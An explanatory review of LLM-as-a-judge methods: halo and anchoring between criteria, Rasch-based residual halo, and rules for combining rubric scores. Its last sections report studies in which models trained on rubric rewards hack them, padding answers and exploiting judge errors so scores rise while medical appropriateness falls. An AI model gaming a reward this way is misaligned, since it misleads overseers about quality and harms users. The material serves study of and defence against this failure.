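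These judges are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The design is still useful because true halo can't explain why a false statement lowers a grammar score.

### When one score affects the next

A judge that scores several criteria in one answer writes the scores one after another, and each score depends partly on the text before it. If the judge has just given a summary a 9 for coherence, that 9 may raise the next score. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, call this an anchoring effect, after people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen.

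In one study, GPT-4 scored news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, while experts' scores correlated at 0.315. The experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate and probably explains part of the gap.

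Stureborg and colleagues tested for anchoring more directly by moving coherence to different positions in the list of criteria and measuring how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts'. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Scoring other criteria first seems to have reduced agreement with the experts slightly. Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for only one criterion per answer.

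Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a related effect in eight models, including some newer ones. The models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with the note. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect.

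The anchor here was an earlier overall score, not a score on another criterion, so this doesn't replicate the 2024 result. In the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the presence of the note also mattered much more than which low score it contained. The judges may have taken the note to mean that the text had already failed, which is fairly reasonable when nobody has told them the score is random. For one criterion to anchor another, later scores would have to rise and fall with earlier ones.

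### An audit of essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a method from educational testing to estimate how much of the correlation remains after allowing for quality. The study is an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam that grades essays on five criteria worth up to 200 points each.

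The judges differed greatly in severity, meaning how high or low they scored in general. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge's average total was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which accounts for severity as well as quality. It compares the chance of each score level with the chance of the level just below it. Leaving out a small term for repeated scoring, the formula is

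log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty

Step difficulty is how hard it is to get from level k − 1 to level k. The model uses these estimates to predict the score each judge will give each essay on each criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. Sunkavalli then standardized the residuals.

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on every criterion, and the judge gives it 160 on all five. The extra 40 points can't come from the judge's general leniency, because the prediction already includes that. The judge liked this essay more than expected, and that raised its score on every criterion. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals (actual minus predicted scores) on different criteria.

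On the Portuguese essays, the ordinary correlations between criteria averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The residual correlations were much lower, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 with a mean of 0.264. The six Anthropic models were all between 0.15 and 0.22, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the highest. If the residuals are mostly error, a correlation of 0.264 makes five criteria equivalent to about 2.4 independent scores.

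### Do AI judges have more halo than people?

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered a test of whether the judges had more residual halo than trained human raters, with a required margin of 0.10. The raters had scored two sets of English essays, and their residual halo was 0.00–0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, for a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' mean was 0.116 higher, just above the required margin.

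In this comparison, the judges scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones, using different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and the result reversed.

| English essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

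No AI judge had more residual halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that AI judges show more of it than trained people, but treats the question as unresolved. That caution is justified because the human raters' values depended heavily on which scores were used to fit the model. They were 0.00–0.26 when Sunkavalli used people's scores alone and 0.36–0.59 when the fit included the AI judges.

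A likely explanation is that the model can only estimate an essay's quality from what its raters agree on. With 11 AI judges and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the AI judges. If the AI judges all share a general impression of an essay, the model counts it as quality and removes it from their residuals, but an impression that only the two people share stays in the people's residuals. The comparison could therefore make the AI judges look better than they are, and the mean of 0.264 on the Portuguese essays might be too low for the same reason.

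The registration also offers less protection here than usual. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the result of the first, and acknowledges that a clear failure might not have prompted the extra check. The original plan is recorded in the author's own files, without an independent timestamp. Still, the paper reports the reversal prominently, even though it undercuts the original finding.

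### Asking about each criterion separately

The usual remedy for halo, which predates AI judges, is to rate one criterion at a time. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook for people who rate workers, recommends rating everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. With an AI judge, a developer can go further and use a separate call for each criterion, so the judge never sees its other scores.

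Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. By the formula for correlated scores, five criteria would then be equivalent to about 3.0 independent scores, up from about 2.2. This was a small exploratory test, and the judges had to answer so briefly that they couldn't reason before scoring.

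A lower correlation between scores doesn't necessarily mean the scores are better. Sunkavalli ran the judges with some randomness, so each separate call added its own noise, which lowers the correlation without making any score more accurate. The paper doesn't report whether the separate scores matched people's scores better. There is therefore much less evidence that separate calls improve accuracy than that they make the scores less correlated.

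Separate calls also can't remove a general impression that comes from the text itself. Hu and colleagues put only one criterion in each prompt, and a false statement in the text still lowered GPT-3.5's score for grammar. The model couldn't have been copying a low accuracy score, because it hadn't written one. This may be why separate calls only halved the residual halo in Sunkavalli's test.

Feuer and colleagues also tested scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately on Arena-Hard-Auto. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that asking for all the scores at once didn't cause the problems they found. Their finding is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, because a judge could separate the criteria better within each answer and still put the same models at the top.

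### Reading the scores as a diagnosis

When a judge scores every criterion in one answer, a low score is weak evidence of a fault on that criterion. The lowest score is a better clue, at least for obvious faults. In Hu and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, the targeted criterion had the largest drop for 11 of the 18 kinds of alteration, including all three kinds of grammatical error and all three kinds of contradiction. The targeted criterion did not have the largest drop for any of the five kinds aimed at fluency or coherence. For two of the 11, the drop was about a tenth of a point or less, which is too small to notice. These results are also averages over many texts, so the scores for a single text would be less reliable.

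A developer can run a small version of this experiment on any judge by taking a few dozen good outputs and making them worse on one criterion at a time. The score for that criterion should fall and the others should stay about the same. Both results need checking, because a judge that gave every output the same score would pass the second check alone.

To look for anchoring, the developer can repeat the original prompt to see how much the scores vary, then change the order of the criteria. If accuracy scores change much more when clarity comes first than they did between repeats, the clarity score is probably affecting the accuracy score.

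Correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria are more informative when compared with those between human scores for the same outputs and criteria. If people's scores for accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.3 and the judge's correlate at 0.9, the judge may have a strong halo effect. The human correlation might also be low because people's scores are noisy, so it helps to have two people score some of the outputs independently and check how closely they agree.

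Feuer and colleagues also use a measure that needs no human scores, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT). For accuracy and clarity, with scores for many models on many questions, it is

HTMT = c / √(a × b)

Here a is the average correlation between accuracy scores on different questions, b is the same for clarity, and c is the average correlation between accuracy scores and clarity scores, ignoring minus signs. If a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0.45, the ratio is 0.9, above the conventional limit of 0.85. A model's clarity score on one question then predicts its accuracy score on another almost as well as its accuracy score on the first question does. This suggests that the two columns contain nearly the same information, but like any high correlation, it doesn't prove halo error.

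If every criterion falls at once, the judge itself may have changed. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average total by 133 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A developer can check for this by rescoring a fixed set of outputs whenever the judge changes. In simulations, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

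Running every check on every output would be expensive, so a developer could use one call for routine scoring and score the criteria separately only for outputs where the result would decide what to fix.

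## How should scores on separate criteria be combined?

A developer who scores accuracy, clarity and safety separately still needs one result to pick a winner or to reward a model in training. The aggregation rule, which combines the scores into one, sets how much weight each criterion gets. Separate scoring lets the developer choose these weights, but it still requires them.

Suppose answer A scores 5 on accuracy, 5 on clarity and 1 on safety, and answer B scores 3, 4 and 3.

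| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.67 | 3.33 | A |
| Half the weight on safety, a quarter on each of the others | 3.00 | 3.25 | B |
| Plain average, but safety must reach 3 | rejected | 3.33 | B |

Weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. In the plain average, one extra point of accuracy makes up for one lost point of safety. When safety carries half the total weight, it takes two. With a minimum safety score of 3, no gain in accuracy or clarity can make up for falling short, so A loses to any answer that meets the minimum.

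### Equal weights

Taking a plain average of the scores has worked surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies that predicted an outcome from several scores, such as a student's later grades from test results and personality ratings. The table shows how well four kinds of prediction correlated with the outcome.

| Outcome | People's overall judgement | Weights fitted to those judgements | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
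|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat people's overall judgement every time, and beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons. The exception had the most data, with 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per weight. The studies of grades had only 90 students and 10 scores. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per weight to do better than equal ones.

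Equal weights do well because quite different weights often produce similar rankings. If X and Y have equal variances and a correlation of r, then

correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and 0.93 when r is 0.5, but only 0.50 when r is −0.5. So equal weights are fairly safe when answers that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others, but riskier for criteria that conflict, such as completeness and conciseness.

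Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which features to consider and bad at combining them. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features did. An AI judge's criterion scores might similarly contain information that is missing from its overall verdict. But most AI answers can only be checked against another judgement, whereas Dawes could check predictions against grades and survival times.

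With equal weights, how much a quality counts also depends on how many criteria it is divided into. Splitting style into two criteria doubles its weight relative to the others. If the 87 criteria in *JudgeProfile* were weighted equally, the 26 for style, communication and social qualities would count for more than twice as much as the 11 for correctness.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even when the criteria are well chosen, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge's accuracy scores average 4 for accurate answers and 1 for inaccurate ones, while its clarity scores average 3.2 for clear answers and 2.8 for unclear ones. Being accurate then raises the total 7.5 times as much as being clear does. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difference in average scores a criterion's reward gain, and show that a criterion's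 influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

The obvious fix, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, made rankings worse in most of the tests Fan and colleagues ran with a small judge, Mistral-7B, even though they used the true labels to get the rescaling right. They measured how often the judge put a whole group of responses in the correct order, with those that truly met more criteria ranked higher. Rescaling lowered this figure from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With two other ways of expressing the scores, rescaling lowered it in three of the four comparisons.

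Part of the reason is that rescaling magnifies noise. In the example, dividing the clarity scores by 0.4 turns a random error of half a point into 1.25 points, which is more than the rescaled gap between a clear answer and an unclear one. A judge that gives clear and unclear answers nearly the same score may be unable to tell them apart reliably, and if so, it is reasonable to give its clarity scores less influence.

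Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two responses. Among the methods they compared, this one produced the best rankings. But their standard of correctness counts every criterion equally, so it can't show whether a user wants the criteria to be equally important.

### Who should choose the weights?

Someone has to decide how much safety matters compared with clarity, and being good at scoring safety doesn't qualify a person to make that decision. Dawes illustrates this with a 1974 dispute in Denver, when the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those criteria.

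The criteria were stopping a person from shooting back, risk of serious injury, and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and everyone accepted it.

It's a good example of separating the two jobs, but the equal weights were less neutral than they look. The experts' ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three criteria equally gave avoiding harm about two thirds of the influence. The city might well have wanted that emphasis, but it resulted from how the researchers had drawn up the list of criteria.

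AI developers can set weights by hand in the same way. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, gives each broad criterion a fixed weight from 0 to 3, and the weights differ by type of task. The weights come from comparing the results of alternatives, so they partly reflect which values worked well in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every prompt has its own list of criteria, each with its own weight.

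### Fitting weights to people's verdicts

A developer can also fit the weights to examples of good judgement, as VisionReward did for its checklist using people's choices between pictures. Cao and colleagues tested this on text with the 21 AI judges in *JudgeProfile*. They kept each judge's criterion judgements fixed and fitted 87 new weights to the preferred answers, or reference labels, in each of their 17 datasets. Most of the labels came from people, and the rest from AI models or benchmarks. They held back a quarter of the pairs for testing.

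Agreement with the labels averaged 66.48% for the judges' own overall verdicts and 71.97% with the new weights. All 21 judges improved on average. But much of the gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench, where the study always paired a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Weights that favour plainness can predict those labels almost perfectly, and accuracy there rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

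On JudgeBench, accuracy fell by 2.35 points on average. Kimi K3, the largest judge, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%, while some weak judges gained more than 10 points. Many JudgeBench comparisons depend on which answer is correct. Perhaps a strong judge that has already worked out the right answer can only become less accurate when that finding is added to 86 others.

Part of the overall gain may come from combining many answers, which reduces random error whatever the weights are. Each new verdict combines up to 174 calls, two for every criterion, while the judge's own verdict came from a single call with the responses in one order. Similarly, in Dawes's table, weights fitted to people's own judgements predicted better than those people did, presumably because a formula applies its weights consistently. A gain over the judge's own verdict also doesn't show that fitted weights would beat equal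 ones.

Cao and colleagues also compared new weights with fine-tuning on four judges. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with either 256 labels from each dataset or all 35,156 training labels.

| Judge | Own verdict | Fine-tuned, 256 | New weights, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | New weights, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
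| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 256 labels per dataset, new weights beat fine-tuning on all four judges, but with all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three. Each label indicates only which answer is better, so a few hundred provide little information about how to change a model's billions of parameters. With thousands, a fine-tuned model can learn patterns that a weighted sum can't express, such as a preference for detail in one kind of question and brevity in another.

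A developer with little data could also combine fitted and equal weights. A blog post named after Dawes's paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests fitting the weights but pulling them towards a common value, so that a criterion gets an unusual weight only when the data strongly support it. Its author hadn't tried the idea.

### Why naming criteria doesn't set their weights

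Telling the judge which criteria matter would be much simpler. Cao and colleagues tried this by writing the six criteria with the largest fitted weights for each judge and dataset into the prompt as a rubric. They compared this with a weighted sum of the judge's existing judgements on the same six criteria. The rubric raised the accuracy of all four judges by 1.2 to 3.0 points. The weighted sum was more accurate than the rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 points for three judges and practically level with it for the fourth.

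The rubric named the criteria but gave no weights, so the judge still had to make the trade-offs itself.

To see what the rubric had changed, Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from its new verdicts and compared them with the weights fitted to the reference labels. A similarity score of 100 means that the two sets have the same proportions. The score rose by between 2 and 20 points for three of the judges, but fell from 58.9 to 54.2 for Qwen3.5-4B, even though that judge's accuracy rose. For all four judges, the original criterion judgements also predicted the new verdicts slightly less well, so the rubric may have changed how the judges read the responses as well as how they weighted the criteria.

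Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the weights are right. For Qwen3.5-4B, the six-criterion sum had a similarity of only 57.3 to the full set of 87 weights, yet its accuracy was within a point of the full set's.

### Does fitting bring the bias back?

The main objection to fitted weights is that they may restore the bias that separate scoring was meant to remove, such as voters' neglect of factual errors. The risk depends heavily on the data. In *JudgeProfile*, the preferred answers tended to be the wordier ones in the Nectar dataset and the less wordy ones in the PPE Best-of-K dataset. Weights fitted to Nectar could therefore make an evaluator reward length.

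With separate scores, the developer can see how much weight each criterion gets and correct it. If verbosity has a large positive weight, the developer can set it to zero, and if accuracy has a suspiciously small one, the developer can raise it.

I think that reply is right, but editing the weight on verbosity may not remove the influence of length. Verbosity and detail tend to be correlated, so the weight on detail may also reflect some of the voters' preference for length. A better check is to pad some answers without adding any content and see whether their scores rise.

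### Weights that change with the prompt

A single set of weights is also too rigid for a system that answers all kinds of questions. Accuracy should count for more in advice about medicines than in a poem. ArmoRM, a reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), was an early attempt to fit the weights to the prompt. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a paper about a toolkit for studying reward models, ArmoRM first gives a response 19 scores. A small "gating" network then uses the prompt to produce 19 weights that add up to one. ArmoRM corrects for bias and combines the weighted scores into a single number.

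Suppose the network weights accuracy at 0.8 and style at 0.2 for a question about drug doses, and the reverse for a request for a poem. An answer that scores 5 on accuracy and 2 on style gets an overall score of 4.4 for the drug question and 2.6 for the poem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models of this kind, though many models have appeared since.

With this flexibility, there is no longer a single list of weights to inspect. *reward-lens* avoids summarizing the gating network as a single direction because the weights vary from prompt to prompt. A developer can look up the weights for any one prompt, but would have to sample many prompts to find out whether, say, safety gets too little weight in questions about chemistry.

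*PrefMoE* (2026) uses a similar gate for judging sequences of a robot's actions. The gate combines several "experts", each of which can specialize in a different pattern of preference during training. This handles disagreement between annotators, but it is harder for a developer to interpret than ArmoRM because the experts don't correspond to named criteria. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes other recent methods that adjust the weights during training, for instance according to how much the model still has to learn. Such weights may help a model learn faster, but they no longer reflect only what its users care about.

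### Minimum requirements

No weight is right for some criteria, because a developer may not want any amount of clarity to make up for dangerous advice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts with a weighted sum and marks some criteria as essential. If a response fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its reward drops to zero. In *RUBAS*, a response that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score on the broad criterion that the rule belongs to, but it can still earn points on the other criteria.

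Criteria can also depend on one another. A response that makes the wrong diagnosis might still earn credit for explaining the treatment well. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by adjusting each score using a graph of how the criteria are related, which a person or model must first create.

A judge's mistakes matter more when an answer must meet a minimum on each essential criterion. Suppose a good answer meets five such criteria and the judge recognizes each one 90% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the answer passes all five only 59% of the time. A single mistake is enough to reject the answer, whereas it would only slightly lower an average. Minimums therefore suit a few criteria that the judge can check reliably.

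The remaining option is to give the judge the whole list of criteria and have it return one score. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this implicit aggregation, as opposed to explicit aggregation, which uses a formula. The developer doesn't have to tune weights, and the judge can consider circumstances that a formula would not cover. But the overall score again has unstated weights, even if the prompt labels some criteria as more important than others.

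### Training on the combined score

The choice of rule matters more when a model trains on the combined score than when the score only ranks existing answers, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns points. If some points are easy to get without improving the answer, the model may learn to collect them, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a weighted checklist, and an AI judge marked which items an answer met. A panel of three stronger models, which was not used in training, checked the judge's marks.

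Some of the hacking exploited the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that one judge, GPT-4o-mini, began to credit as training went on. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the rejected cases, the answer typically met only part of an item, implied something it should have stated, or was merely on the right topic. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

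Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the checklist, but preferred the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists mostly rewarded answers for what they contained and didn't cover important failures, though their evidence is correlational.

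*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes much of it to the weighted sum. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. An AI judge scored the answers for coverage, using detailed checklists like those in training, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

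| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, where a whole group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge scores the whole list at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to a question about a baby with a fever. The response failed both of the doctors' criteria, but a developer who looked only at coverage would have seen an improvement.

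In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about emergency care, and it's far easier to produce. The study tested for this incentive before any training by editing 300 of the original model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. For comparison, paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

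Grouping criteria can increase the reward a model gains from learning a hard one. Suppose a model earns either 0.1 for each of three criteria it meets, or 0.3 only if it meets all three. It meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time, independently, and never meets the hard one. Learning to always meet the hard one would add 0.1 to its average reward under the sum, but 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24, under the grouped rule. ProRubric, the study's own method, also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

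The table is good evidence that the aggregation rule matters, since the grouped and whole-list versions used the original wording of the criteria. But those versions recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness. The study attributes the rest to points that a model can still trade between groups. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a version of ProRubric with just one group, which leaves nothing to trade, scored 36.9, practically the same. That version gave the model less to learn from, since about two thirds of the sets of answers it compared got identical rewards. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the checklists omitted important failures could account for much of the remaining loss.

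Leaving the judge to combine the criteria worked about as well as ProRubric. This is also awkward for anyone worried about aspect bias, because that rule is the least transparent and was still one of the better rewards, at least in medicine.

In one comparison, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a checklist disagreed too much to settle whether the training did harm. In science, one preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and another in 90%.

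Several remedies keep the summed score. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model can't keep optimizing for the same items. Every 20 steps, it also has the training judge and a stronger judge from another company's model family grade the same answers to new questions, and tracks how far the training judge overrates them. This helps show when the training judge is being fooled. But if both judges use the same rubric, the comparison won't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover, so a developer also needs criteria or human readers that weren't used in training.
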